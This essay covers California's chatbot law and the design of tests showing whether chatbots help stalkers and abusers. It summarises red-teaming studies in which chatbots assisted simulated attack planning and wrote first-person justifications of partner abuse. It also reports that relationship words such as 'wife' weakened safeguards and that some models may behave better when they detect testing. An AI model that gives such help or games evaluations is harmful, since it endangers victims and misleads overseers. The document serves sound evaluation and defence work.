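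This works well for apps but less well for a chatbot in a web browser, where the signal may not be available. Eichen and Leong explain that companies would there have to follow proposed state rules, which allow facial analysis, identity documents or cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor. A user's own statement of age would not be enough. The cryptographic methods would largely meet the privacy objection, but the rules don't require companies to use them.

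A company can avoid age checks by treating everyone as a child. It would then have to limit each user to two hours of chat a day unless it knew that the user was an adult, so few companies are likely to choose this.

The device signal also creates a risk that an abusability test should cover. A controlling man who sets up his partner's phone could register her as a child, link his own account as her parent's, and restrict her use of a chatbot.

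The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed an earlier California chatbot bill on free speech grounds, according to Pluribus News. Padilla, who wrote both SB 243 and Adam's Law, said he did not see the problem. The Assembly committee's staff argue that text an AI system produces on its own is not a person's speech, but acknowledge that courts have only begun to consider this. The EFF also criticised the social media law Newsom signed on the same day, saying it could cut young people off from essential information. Adam's Law lets children keep using chatbots, but it may have a similar effect if companies find it cheaper to exclude them.

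### Harm to someone other than the user

The Assembly committee knew that chatbots could contribute to attacks on others. Its analysis includes a Finnish case in which a 16-year-old boy stabbed three younger girls at a school after using ChatGPT to help plan the attack. The final law offers some protection in such cases, but only if the user is a child.

| User | Person harmed | Must the company assess and reduce the risk? | Must it try to stop the chatbot encouraging the harm? |
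|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Another child | Probably | Yes |
| Child | Adult | It may have to assess the risk, but not reduce it | Yes |
| Adult | Child | No | Only if it gives all users the children's protections |
| Adult | Adult | No | Only if it gives all users the children's protections |

The first row is marked "probably" because the law refers to harm "to a child" from "the child's use" of a chatbot, and a court could decide that both phrases mean the same child. The rule in the last column is clearer because it covers encouraging a child to cause "physical or severe emotional harm to others", and stalking can cause both. But it doesn't obviously cover a chatbot that supplies a classmate's address without encouraging any harm.

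Under Adam's Law, a teenager who is being stalked might be able to sue if a chatbot encouraged another child to harm her, because the law gives the right to sue to "a child" and not only to a child user. Her parents can also report the problem, because companies must accept third-party reports about risks to children. A woman whose former husband uses a chatbot to follow her has neither right under this law.

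Some other states go a little further for adults. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve laws require protocols for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and that several, which they don't name, extend these protocols to violence against others. Such a protocol might apply when a man writes that he wants to hurt his former partner, but probably not when he calmly asks where she lives. It also takes effect during a conversation, and Tobey and colleagues report no state requirement to test before release whether a chatbot would help one adult stalk another.

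## What published tests of chatbots have found

Researchers and campaigners have tested chatbots without being legally required to. Four studies published in 2026 are relevant to whether a chatbot would help a stalker or an abusive partner, or fail the person being abused. In one, researchers posed as people planning attacks. In another, researchers asked chatbots to justify abuse, and the other two studies used victims' questions. All four tested chatbots as they were in 2025 or earlier, and none included Grok, which gave Futurism's reporters plans for stalking.

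### Users who seem to be planning an attack

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots together in November and December 2025. The Center published its report, *Killer Apps*, in March 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations of politicians and bombings of places of worship. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, using one account in the United States and one in Ireland.

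Each conversation had four messages. The first two suggested that the user was thinking about violence, and the last two asked for practical help, such as information about a place or a weapon. The researchers tried each combination twice and collected 720 answers, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. That is 72 answers per chatbot, which is consistent with running 18 scenarios twice and scoring two answers each time.

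Some of the requests for help would have been ordinary on their own. A new pupil might want a map of a school. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* explains that to see the danger, the chatbot had to connect the request with clues in earlier messages, such as racist remarks or antisemitic ideas. Placing clues in earlier messages would also suit a test for stalking.

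According to the data site Voronoi, the researchers scored an answer as "assisted" if it gave information that could support the violence, "refused" if the chatbot declined, and "not actionable" if it contained nothing useful or harmful. They also recorded whether the chatbot discouraged the user. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that, on average, the chatbots assisted in three-quarters of cases and discouraged the user in 12 per cent. *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a post on the blog Collecting My Thoughts that reproduces the key findings, gives some results for individual chatbots.

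| Chatbot | Assisted | Refused | Attitude to the violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 31% | 68% | Discouraged it in 76% of answers |
| Snapchat My AI | At most 46% | 54% | Did not reliably discourage it |
| ChatGPT | 61% | At most 39% | Occasionally discouraged it |
| Meta AI | 97% | At most 3% | Did not reliably discourage it |
| Perplexity | 100% | 0% | Did not reliably discourage it |
| Character.AI | More than half | Less than half | Encouraged it in seven cases |
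| DeepSeek | More than half | Less than half | Occasionally discouraged it |
| Gemini, Copilot and Replika | More than half | Less than half | Did not reliably discourage it |

Claude did best, but it discouraged users more often than it refused them. If both percentages refer to the same 72 answers, Claude tried to talk the user out of violence but still gave some help in at least five of them. Claude also gave most of the discouraging answers in the test. The other nine chatbots discouraged users in about 5 per cent of their answers on average.

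The middle of the ranking is less certain because the numbers are small. My AI refused in 39 of 72 answers, so three fewer refusals would have left it at half. Gizmodo describes My AI as a version of ChatGPT inside Snapchat, yet ChatGPT assisted in most of its answers. If so, the difference probably comes from Snapchat's instructions and filters or from the model version, and results for one product are a poor guide to another built on the same technology.

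Character.AI encouraged violence while playing a character from a Japanese cartoon. In one case, it suggested how the user could attack a company's chief executive and only then displayed a notice that a filter had intervened, too late to stop the user from reading the suggestion.

### How the companies replied

Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem, and Microsoft also reported a fix. Google said the researchers had tested an older model that no longer powered Gemini, and that some of its answers had been appropriate. OpenAI called the researchers' methods "flawed and misleading" but said it had since updated its model to better detect and refuse violent requests. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers, which tell users that the conversations are fictional.

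Google's point is fair, but a company that updates its models often can say the same about almost any result, because outside researchers need months to score and publish a test. Such a company could answer more convincingly by running the same test on the new model and publishing the score. The reported replies included no new scores, so readers can't tell how much any of the fixes helped.

The press reports don't explain what OpenAI thought was flawed. They also describe no comparison with harmless users, so the scores don't measure how often the chatbots wrongly refuse harmless requests.

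The results may also overstate how well the chatbots would handle stalking. Someone who has just expressed hatred of a religious group and asks about weapons gives a fairly strong warning, much stronger than that given by a man who says he misses his former partner and asks when her gym closes.

### What chatbots tell victims

Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, focused on victims of abuse, whom safeguards are supposed to protect. They tested two general models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots made for victims of abusive partners: Ruth, which runs on a Claude model, and Aimee, which runs on a GPT model. The National Domestic Violence Hotline in the United States recommends Ruth.

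The researchers gathered 1,183 questions from earlier studies and from Reddit and Quora. They narrowed these to 193, which covered 17 types of abuse and 28 means of committing it. Of the 193 questions, 139 were from victims and 54 looked as though an abuser might have asked them. The researchers scored GPT-4o on all the victims' questions and the other three chatbots on 43 each, for a total of 268 answers.

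Two experts rated whether each answer was accurate, complete and safe to follow. They checked the answers against about three trusted sources per question, such as guidance from organisations that support victims. On a trial set of 30 answers, their ratings agreed well beyond chance.

Testers found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the chatbots' answers. GPT-4o had the lowest share of partly or mostly inaccurate answers, at 44 per cent, and Ruth the highest, at 62 per cent. GPT-4o also had the lowest share of unsafe answers, at 54 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for Aimee. The specialist chatbots were no better overall than the general ones.

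The standard was strict, since an answer could fail by leaving out one useful point, but some of the omissions were dangerous. In 80 cases, the answer did not warn that a change might provoke the abuser. Suppose a woman changes all her passwords on a chatbot's advice. Her husband, who has been reading her messages, is locked out and knows why. The advice was technically correct, but she needed a plan for his reaction before she followed it.

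Other answers were wrong. In 21 cases, the chatbots suggested a VPN against spyware, stolen accounts or harassment, none of which a VPN stops. In 16 cases, they recommended new passwords in response to online harassment, including to someone whose former partner had published an intimate video. Five answers suggested jamming or faking location signals, although jamming is illegal in the United States.

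Prakash and colleagues then asked 114 people who had experienced such abuse to rate the answers, without asking them to judge accuracy. The participants felt most confident about following Aimee's advice, which the experts had most often judged unsafe. Their ratings showed no clear difference between answers the experts considered perfect and the rest, though the comparison included only 22 perfect answers. A developer that relied on victims' ratings to improve its chatbot could therefore miss unsafe advice, much as OpenAI missed flattery when it relied on users' approval.

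The participants noticed practical problems that a technical expert might overlook. One doubted that she could get her own phone contract while her spouse paid the bills, and expected an argument about why she wanted one. Others found the answers too long. The chatbot Ruth replied to one request for help with 692 words.

### What over-refusal would cost a victim

All four chatbots tried to answer every question, so Prakash and colleagues measured poor advice rather than over-refusal. They also made refusal less likely by telling the general models that the user was a victim and that safety came first. They added these instructions because simpler ones had often produced answers that neglected safety. A frightened person who types only a short question may get worse advice, or a refusal.

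In a second study, *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) collected 2,797 questions from a decade of posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. In September 2025 they put 50 of them to the free versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two chatbots for victims, Ruth and HopeChat. They compared the answers with Google results and the original Reddit replies, which gives some idea of what a victim would find elsewhere after a chatbot refused to help.

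| Where a victim might look | Questions that got relevant help | Damaging advice in the sample checked by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first ten results | 91% | 17.3% of 236 relevant pages |
| Replies on Reddit | 52% of questions whose posts received comments | 13.3% of 30 relevant threads |
| Five chatbots | 72% for HopeChat, 88–96% for the others | 19.6% of 250 answers |

Damaging advice here means a recommendation that could increase the danger or destroy evidence, such as telling someone to block an abuser at once without considering how he might react. The Reddit figure comes from only four threads, so it doesn't show that Reddit is safer. If a chatbot turned a victim away, she would probably find something relevant on Google, but she would have to pick it out herself, and the advice might be just as risky. For about two-thirds of the questions, at least one of the Google results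 contained a link that several security tools had flagged as malicious or suspicious.

Prakash and colleagues know of only three clinics in the United States that specialise in technology-facilitated abuse. A chatbot that refuses to answer a victim and refers her to a specialist service therefore helps her only if the service can see her in time.

These studies don't show whether chatbots improved, because the 19.6 per cent figure isn't comparable with the 54 to 74 per cent of answers that Prakash and colleagues considered unsafe. Tabassum and colleagues tested mostly newer models, but they counted recommendations that could do damage, whereas Prakash and colleagues also counted missing warnings.

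Prakash and colleagues also gave the chatbots the questions that might have come from abusers. All four helped with some of them. Ruth and Aimee, which were built to protect victims, each answered two-thirds, though each seems to have been asked only six. The general models had received the usual introduction describing the user as a victim, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to someone who gave no explanation. It does suggest that a chatbot for victims needs its own tests for misuse, since an abuser can open the same website.

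### Asking a chatbot to justify abuse

*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) focused on abusers. On 21 December 2025, the three University of Barcelona researchers asked six chatbots to write short first-person justifications of digital abuse. In these texts, a man explained why it was acceptable to monitor a woman, threaten her, harass her sexually or share intimate images of her.

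The researchers varied the couple's relationship, the kind of abuse, whether the woman had ever consented, and how strongly she was resisting, which gave 320 combinations. They wrote five versions of each, so every chatbot received 1,600 requests, each in a new conversation.

| Chatbot | Refused | Wrote it with a warning | Wrote it without a warning | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 2512 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 | 0.0% |
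| DeepSeek Chat | 3 | 3 | 1,594 | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 6 | 5 | 1,589 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 13 | 1,573 | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1,458 | 68 | 74 | 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,546 | 43 | 11 | 96.6% |

Lyu and colleagues counted a justification as a failure even when it came with a warning. This was right, because the man who asked for it can delete the warning and send the rest. In the example of a typical Claude answer, the model first called the behaviour wrong, then talked about care and openness between partners, and ended with the justification he had asked for.

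The two chatbots that usually refused, ChatGPT and Claude, complied most often when the woman was the man's current partner. ChatGPT wrote the justification in 19.1 per cent of requests about a long-term partner and 15.3 per cent about a wife or live-in partner, compared with 3.4 per cent about a stranger. Claude wrote it in 30 of 320 requests about a wife or live-in partner and 1 of 320 about a stranger.

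Former partners matter most for many stalking cases, and ChatGPT's result here is more encouraging than the paper's headline. The paper's totals imply only about 21 failures among the 640 requests about former partners and women the man was dating, or roughly 3 per cent, about the same as for strangers. Of Claude's 54 failures, 37 involved monitoring and tracking, the kind of abuse closest to stalking.

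To check that the relationship itself made the difference, the researchers wrote 300 pairs of requests, identical except for the description of the woman. ChatGPT failed 4.4 times as often when she was a partner, and Claude 10.8 times as often. The researchers chose more of these pairs from situations where chatbots had already failed, so the ratios don't describe ordinary use. But they are good evidence that a word such as "wife" can weaken a safeguard.

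Lyu and colleagues connect this with the legal scholar Elizabeth Schneider's 1991 argument that the law had long treated violence at home as a private matter. They suggest that chatbots reproduce this pattern, which they call the Domestic Unprotected Zone. They also consider a simpler explanation, that training texts contain many innocent messages between partners, which makes the harmful ones harder for a model to distinguish. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a developer's remedy starts with separate test results for partners, former partners and strangers.

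### Why criticising an answer did not fix it

The researchers also tried two ways of correcting the chatbots. The first was to put a short note before each request, saying that it would be assessed under the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women. All six chatbots then refused almost everything, including the four that had hardly ever refused before. Those four could evidently recognise the abuse but had not treated it as a reason to refuse.

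Lyu and colleagues did not report testing the note on legitimate requests, such as one from a counsellor preparing a training exercise or a woman trying to understand her husband's excuses. A developer would have to find out what else the note blocked before adding a similar one to its standing instructions.

In the second approach, the researchers let a chatbot write a justification, then told it in the same conversation that the text was harmful. The chatbots agreed every time. When the researchers made the same requests in new conversations that day, Claude wrote the justification again in 52 of 54 cases and ChatGPT in 137 of 142. A week later, the figures were 54 and 140.

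A chatbot's apology is therefore not a reactive fix. A user who objects to an answer may wrongly believe that the next person will get a better one. These requests failed so consistently, though, that they would make a reliable check on later versions.

The experiment covers only single requests in English, and the requested text is not practical help. A message describing constant monitoring as love could pressure a woman to put up with it, but it wouldn't help a man follow her. A chatbot might refuse to write the message but still find her address, or the reverse.

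### General benchmarks and combined scores

Prakash and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that SafetyBench and another broad benchmark include questions about security and privacy, but these were multiple-choice questions written by researchers, not taken from real users. A model can correctly answer that secretly tracking someone is wrong and still help a user do it.

Prakash and colleagues believed theirs was the first study to evaluate chatbots on technology-facilitated abuse. Lyu and colleagues found that earlier research on chatbots and partner violence had mostly dealt with detecting hostile language, moderating content or supporting victims, and had not examined whether chatbots would write an abuser's justifications.

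Developers' system cards could report such results for every new model. But a single refusal rate, such as the one in xAI's card for Grok 4.6, can hide a serious weakness. In Lyu and colleagues' test, Claude refused 96.6 per cent of requests overall but failed to refuse about 9 per cent of those in which the woman was a wife or live-in partner. They recommend that developers report refusals separately by relationship, kind of abuse and strength of the victim's resistance.

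### What these tests did not measure

Futurism's and Refuge's tests gave no refusal rate for stalking. The larger studies have rates, but for other kinds of request.

| Test | Practical help with stalking | Victims' questions | Length of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Killer Apps* | No, planned attacks | No | Four messages |
| Prakash and colleagues | A few questions that an abuser might ask | Yes | One question |
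| Tabassum and colleagues | No | Yes | One question |
| Lyu and colleagues | No, justifications of abuse | No | One request, sometimes followed by criticism |

None of the four studies gives a reliable refusal rate for requests to find, follow or secretly monitor a particular person. None compares an abuser's request with a victim's version of the same request, so they can't show whether a chatbot that refuses the abuser would still answer the victim. They also don't measure how much live search adds to the danger by supplying current details about a target.

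Some of the material for such a test exists. While collecting victims' questions, Tabassum and colleagues also found 242 that seemed to come from people with abusive intent, but left them out because their study was about victims. Prakash and colleagues have published their own set of questions, including the 54 that an abuser might have asked.

The longest scripted conversation in these four studies had four messages. Encouragement over several months, like that alleged in the stalking victim's lawsuit against OpenAI, would be harder to test.

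## What evidence would show that a chatbot refuses to help stalkers and abusers

Before release, a developer could measure how often its chatbot helps someone find, follow or control a particular person, which these four studies did not measure. The methods already exist. The developer would keep a file of likely abuses, the test requests, the answers and scores, and the release decision. The example here uses a hypothetical company and hypothetical figures. The company is about to release a general chatbot with live search and a memory of earlier conversations.

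### A list of abusers and their purposes

The file begins with a list of who might misuse the chatbot and what they would want from it. McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls, so the company needs people who work with victims to write the list with its testers. They can check it against the 17 types of abuse in Prakash and colleagues' catalogue, which draws partly on interviews with survivors and on forums where abusers exchanged advice.

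| Purpose | Who might misuse the chatbot | Who might ask something similar for a good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | A former partner or an obsessed fan | A woman checking whether strangers can find her address |
| Monitoring | A jealous partner | Someone who suspects that her phone reveals where she is |
| Impersonating | A former friend | Someone reporting a fake account in her name |
| Harassing | A rejected acquaintance | A victim collecting abusive messages for the police |
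| Controlling | A husband who runs the household's accounts | A support worker helping a client separate her accounts from his |

For each purpose, the testers write requests about current partners, former partners, acquaintances and strangers, since a word such as "wife" can weaken a safeguard. Fifteen situations for each combination of purpose and relationship would make 300 requests. The list also needs an entry for encouragement, because in most of the known stalking cases the chatbot encouraged a user's fixation without giving instructions.

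### Pairing each request with a legitimate one

The testers then write a second version of each request, as if it came from a victim or a professional, keeping the task and level of detail the same. Otherwise the chatbot might refuse the abuser's version only because it was longer or more technical.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a general test built this way. It has 115 sets, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. A set counts as safe only if the model answers all three safely. This is stricter than averaging over individual answers. Suppose the company's chatbot mishandles 30 of the 300 abusers' requests and 30 of the 300 legitimate ones, all from different pairs. It has answered 90 per cent of the requests well, but it has answered both requests well in only 80 per cent of the pairs.

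Uppaal and colleagues also wrote four paraphrases of each ambiguous request. Averaged over 20 models, all five wordings got safe answers for only 53 per cent of requests. All five got unsafe answers for 21 per cent, and for the remaining 25 per cent safety depended on the wording. A stalker who is refused can rephrase the question, so the company should test several wordings too.

In some pairs, the two requests will be identical, such as when both only ask for an address. The file should then specify one answer that is acceptable for both. Other pairs differ only in whether the person being watched has agreed. Prakash and colleagues note that software sold to parents can do much the same things as software sold to abusers, and that chatbots often recommend the parental software because app stores allow it. Testers should check whether the chatbot recommends this software to someone who wants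 to watch another adult.

### Testing the finished product

The company should test the chatbot with the standing instructions, filters, search tool and memory that users will get. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different standing instructions. Every model refused more readily when the instructions prioritized refusing unsafe requests than when they prioritized direct answers. A refusal rate measured on the model alone may therefore differ from that of the released chatbot.

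To test live search, testers can put up web pages about invented people. To test memory, they can start from an account that already contains several weeks of conversation about the same woman. To test whether the chatbot encourages the user, they can have a program play a man with a grievance over dozens of messages, following a character that a specialist has written.

These conversations take a lot of work for the evidence they provide. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a tester who adapts each message to the last answer has run one trial, however many messages it took. A company that runs 50 long conversations therefore has 50 results, even if the conversations contain several thousand messages.

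### Repeating each request

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so one may refuse a request and then help when asked again. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each with varying settings. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests did not always get the same kind of response.

Turning the randomness down doesn't solve the problem. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) still found failures in about 5.5 per cent of answers at the lowest setting. Models that looked alike after three or fewer tries per request differed when Broadwater repeated the requests many more times.

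Larger models may give more stable results than most of those in the two studies. But Larsen found that results were most stable for self-harm, where the rules are fairly clear, and least stable for copyright, where they aren't. Dual-use requests about tracking are probably closer to copyright in this respect.

If a request gets a harmful answer one time in ten, a single try will miss the fault 90 per cent of the time. Ten tries will miss it 35 per cent of the time, and 30 tries about 4 per cent.

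### Checking the scores

The company should decide what counts as a failure before anyone sees the answers, because the definition can greatly change the result. If Lyu and colleagues had not counted justifications of abuse that came with a warning as failures, Claude's failure rate in their test would have been 0.7 per cent instead of 3.4 per cent.

Scorers need at least three categories: refusals, safe help and harmful help. A chatbot that says no but then suggests where to find the person the user is looking for has given harmful help. A chatbot that asks why the user needs the information has not yet refused or helped, though Gupta and Tanwisuth say standard tests often score such questions as refusals.

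With thousands of answers, a program will have to do most of the scoring, and people trained to recognise abuse should check its work. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, two people first scored 240 answers separately. Their agreement was 0.87, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A program then labelled about 85 per cent of the answers, and people checked the rest, especially the borderline ones. Two people also rechecked all 196 failures by ChatGPT and Claude.

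The company should also have people check a random sample of the answers the program marked as safe. When Uppaal and colleagues compared their automatic grader with human raters, it was too lenient on ambiguous requests by about 0.7 points on a harm scale from 0 to 3. These requests matter most for stalking. If a grader notices only 70 per cent of harmful answers, finding none in 300 requests is about as informative as a perfect grader finding none in 210.

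### What 300 refusals would prove

Even if the chatbot gives no harmful answer to any of the abusers' 300 requests, the company can't conclude that it never will. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for estimating the remaining risk. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. By the same rule, a chatbot that gave no harmful answers to 300 requests could still give them to about 1 per cent of such requests.

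A chatbot that failed 1 per cent of the time would have only a 4.9 per cent chance of getting through 300 independent requests without a failure (0.99<sup>300</sup>). If a chatbot does get through all 300, its true failure rate is therefore probably below 1 per cent.

| Harmful answers in independent requests | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 15 | 18% |
| 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
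| 0 of 60 | 4.9% |
| 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 of 300 | 1.6% |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0.1% |

The small samples matter because a good average can hide a weakness. The company has 60 requests for each purpose, so even if the chatbot refused every monitoring request, its true failure rate could plausibly be nearly 5 per cent. Only 15 of the requests involve a husband who wants to monitor his wife. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent for each of the five purposes, the company would need about 1,500 requests in total.

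Even a 1 per cent failure rate matters, because a stalker who is refused can try again. If each try independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has about an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>). If the chatbot receives 10,000 such requests a day, it will give about 100 harmful answers a day.

The average would be the same if 297 of the requests never succeeded and three succeeded every time. Most stalkers would then get no help however often they tried, but a few would get it at once. The company can find out which pattern its chatbot has by repeating each request, and three requests that always succeed are much easier to fix than a slight weakness across all 300.

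These calculations assume that the requests are independent. If the company collects ten answers to each of 300 requests, it has 3,000 answers but still can't use the last row of the table, because it has tried only 300 requests. Similarly worded requests cause the same problem. Suppose the 300 requests are 30 situations in ten wordings each, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers about the same situation. By a standard correction that Kaur describes, they count as only about 158 independent requests (300 ÷ 1.9), and the plausible failure rate rises to about 1.9 per cent.

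The test requests also have to resemble what abusers really ask, and a larger sample doesn't make up for unrealistic requests. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test requests with about 9,000 real user queries. The test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tests differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this. A company that already runs a chatbot could compare its test requests about stalking with abusive requests in its own records.

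### Why most refusals could be wrong

Suppose that 10,000 people ask the chatbot how phones or people can be tracked, and that 100 of them are malicious. A safeguard correctly refuses 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the others. It therefore refuses 95 requests correctly and 198 wrongly (2 per cent of 9,900).

Although the safeguard is quite accurate, about two-thirds of the people it refuses had a legitimate reason to ask, because legitimate users are so much more common. Some of the 198 will be novelists or curious people who lose very little. Others may be women who think a former partner is following them.

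Telling the chatbot to be more careful might block the five malicious requests that got through, but Gupta and Tanwisuth explain why it can also make the chatbot refuse more harmless requests. They separate a model's willingness to refuse from its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which they measure as d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and z turns each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For the safeguard in the example, d′ is 1.64 + 2.05, or about 3.7.

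In their tests, standing instructions mostly changed how readily the models refused and had much less effect on d′. If d′ stays at 3.7 and the company makes the chatbot strict enough to catch 99 per cent of malicious requests, the formula gives a wrongful refusal rate of about 8.5 per cent. The chatbot would then stop four more abusers and turn away about 640 more legitimate users.

| Hypothetical case, per 10,000 questions | Right refusals | Malicious requests answered | Wrong refusals |
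|---|---|---|---|
| Original safeguard | 95 | 5 | 198 |
| Stricter instructions, same ability to tell requests apart | 99 | 1 | About 840 |
| Weaker model (d′ = 2.4) that catches 95% | 95 | 5 | About 2,200 |
| Original safeguard, but 8% of users are malicious | 760 | 40 | 184 |

The weaker model is closer to what Gupta and Tanwisuth measured, since their averages for different kinds of instruction included values from 2.25 to 2.46. They used general harmful requests and tested the three leading commercial models on no more than 30 requests each, so the third row can't predict how a particular chatbot will perform, but it shows that a wrongful refusal rate of 2 per cent is optimistic.

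The last row uses the proportion of apparently abusive questions that Tabassum and colleagues found on a Reddit forum about stalking. A chatbot's users may be very different from that forum's. Without a good estimate of how many of its users are malicious, the company can't tell whether most of its refusals are right. It should therefore report the two error rates separately and show the result for several possible proportions of malicious users.

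### When a partial answer is better than a refusal

The calculation treats every answer as either help or refusal, but a chatbot can also give the information that would help a victim and leave out what would help an abuser. If asked about phone tracking, it could explain how users can check their own devices and accounts, warn that sudden changes may alert an abuser, and suggest a specialist service, without explaining how to track anyone else. If someone asks for an old friend's address, it could suggest sending a message through a mutual acquaintance.

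*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. An older model had learned to judge the user's apparent intent. It fully answered a technical question about fireworks but refused a slightly more suspicious wording of the same question. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead scored the answer for helpfulness and safety, then multiplied the two scores.

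With invented scores, multiplying helpfulness by safety might give full instructions for tracking someone a score of 0 (1 × 0), a bare refusal 0.2 (0.2 × 1) and a safety-focused answer 0.7 (0.7 × 1), so training would favour the safety-focused answer. If the user states an intention to hurt someone, OpenAI's policy calls for refusal, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, it made answers to dual-use requests safer and was about as safe on openly malicious ones. The requests included attempts to find other people's private information, but more than half concerned other kinds of wrongdoing, so the overall result is weak evidence of how the approach handles stalking.

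The kind of partial answer a chatbot gives matters. OpenAI's policy allows general overviews of some criminal tactics. Uppaal and colleagues found that their grader judged 58 per cent of models' general answers about the original risky topic unsafe, no better than the 52 per cent for direct answers. When models turned the request into a safer task and helped with that, the grader judged only 19 per cent of the answers unsafe. The models chose how to answer and may have kept general answers for the riskiest questions, which would exaggerate the difference. Still, the result is a good reason to prefer explaining how to check your own phone to giving an overview of how people track phones.

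Suppose the chatbot gave this kind of partial answer to all 293 people whom the safeguard would have refused. The 198 legitimate users would get some help, but if 19 per cent of the answers were unsafe, about 18 of the 95 malicious users would get something harmful that a refusal would have withheld. Partial answers are better than refusals only if the company can make them much safer than that, so it has to test them just as strictly.

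The people who score these answers should also check whether each one includes a warning to the victim about how her abuser might react, even when the technical advice is correct.

### Setting the threshold and naming the version

The file can support a release gate only if the company sets its thresholds before testing. The company might require, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below 1 per cent for each purpose, and require that the chatbot wrongly refuse no more than 3 per cent of legitimate requests. It should also fix the number of requests in advance, so that no one can stop the test after a lucky run or extend it after an unlucky one.

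If the chatbot fails on one of 300 test requests, the company can't simply correct that answer, run the same 300 again and report no failures, because the chatbot has now been corrected using a request from the test. The retest needs new requests. If the company wants to allow for one failure, it should plan from the start to use about 473 requests.

The company also has to show that the test could have found a problem. Kaur recommends running it on a model known to give the harmful answers. A version from before refusal training would often work. If the test also finds few failures in that model, a good result for the finished chatbot is very weak evidence that it refuses harmful requests.

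The company should report each result with the test date and the exact versions of the model, its standing instructions, filters and search tool. When any of these components changes, it should repeat the affected tests. Kaur calculates that reliably showing a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent takes about 3,700 requests for each version, so the company should be cautious about claiming progress from one version to the next.

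Developers rarely publish enough detail for anyone to check claims that a chatbot refuses to help stalkers and abusers. In nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both failures and tests. Even exact numbers can be unclear. Anthropic reported that its older Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal for four of 328 harmful requests. But it had collected five answers to each request, so a reader can't work out how often a single answer was harmful.

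### Letting an outsider repeat the tests

In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), who helped found a Twitter team that studied the ethics of the company's algorithms, objects that AI companies run their own tests, choose the methods and even define the harm. Belli contrasts this with food safety in Europe, where the law defines what is safe and public authorities take samples. An outside tester could do something similar for stalking by choosing new requests from the company's list of abuses and running them on the same version of the chatbot.

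The tester needs a right of access that the company cannot withdraw at will. Social media companies once voluntarily let researchers study their data, but Belli recalls that Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021 and Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023. An AI company could also withdraw access after a bad result.

Outside testers also need to keep some of their test requests secret. If all the requests are public, developers can train their chatbots to refuse those particular wordings, and a high refusal rate will no longer show how a chatbot responds to new ones. This can happen by accident if the requests end up in training data. A complete list of realistic requests might also give abusers ideas.

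The remedy is to publish the categories, the method and a few harmless examples, and have an independent body keep the remaining requests secret. The body would test each new version with requests that the developer has not seen. If the chatbot refused 99 per cent of the published requests but only 90 per cent of the secret ones, the developer would probably have trained it too narrowly. The body would have to replace its requests regularly, because a developer can record any requests sent to its computers.

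Withholding test requests doesn't help if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Testers can make their conversations more realistic, but they can't be sure this works, and they will have to compare test results with what happens after release.

### What testing cannot foresee

Abusers will think of things that no tester did, such as combining several innocent-looking features, so the file shouldn't be treated as a guarantee. It should still cover familiar abuses.

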